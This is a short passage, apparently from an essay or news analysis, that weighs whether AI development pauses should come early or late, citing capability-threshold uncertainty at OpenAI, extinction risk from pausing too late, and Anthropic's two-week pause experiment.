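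An earlier pause provides more calendar time than a later one, which matters because negotiators, legislators and people training for a new career don't work four times as fast just because AI does. Six months might be enough to draft a law or start serious talks with China, but six weeks almost certainly wouldn't be. Research that AI can greatly speed up is best left for the later pause. A government that wants a treaty should therefore slow down early, while a company that needs to test a finished system should keep some of its lead for the end.

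Pausing just before AI becomes dangerous also requires knowing the level of capability at which that happens. Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the next capabilities to emerge. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year and the company misjudges the dangerous level by a factor of 12, its pause will come a year too early or too late. Pausing too early would waste some time, but pausing too late may result in human extinction.

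People may treat an early pause as a false alarm. If nothing terrible happens, the companies that stopped will have lost customers, and their shareholders will be less patient the next time. An early slowdown therefore works better as a rule that keeps a moderate pace for years than as a dramatic halt. It would also give companies and inspectors practice with waiting periods and outside checks before a mistake becomes irreversible, which is partly why Lifland values Anthropic's two-week experiment.
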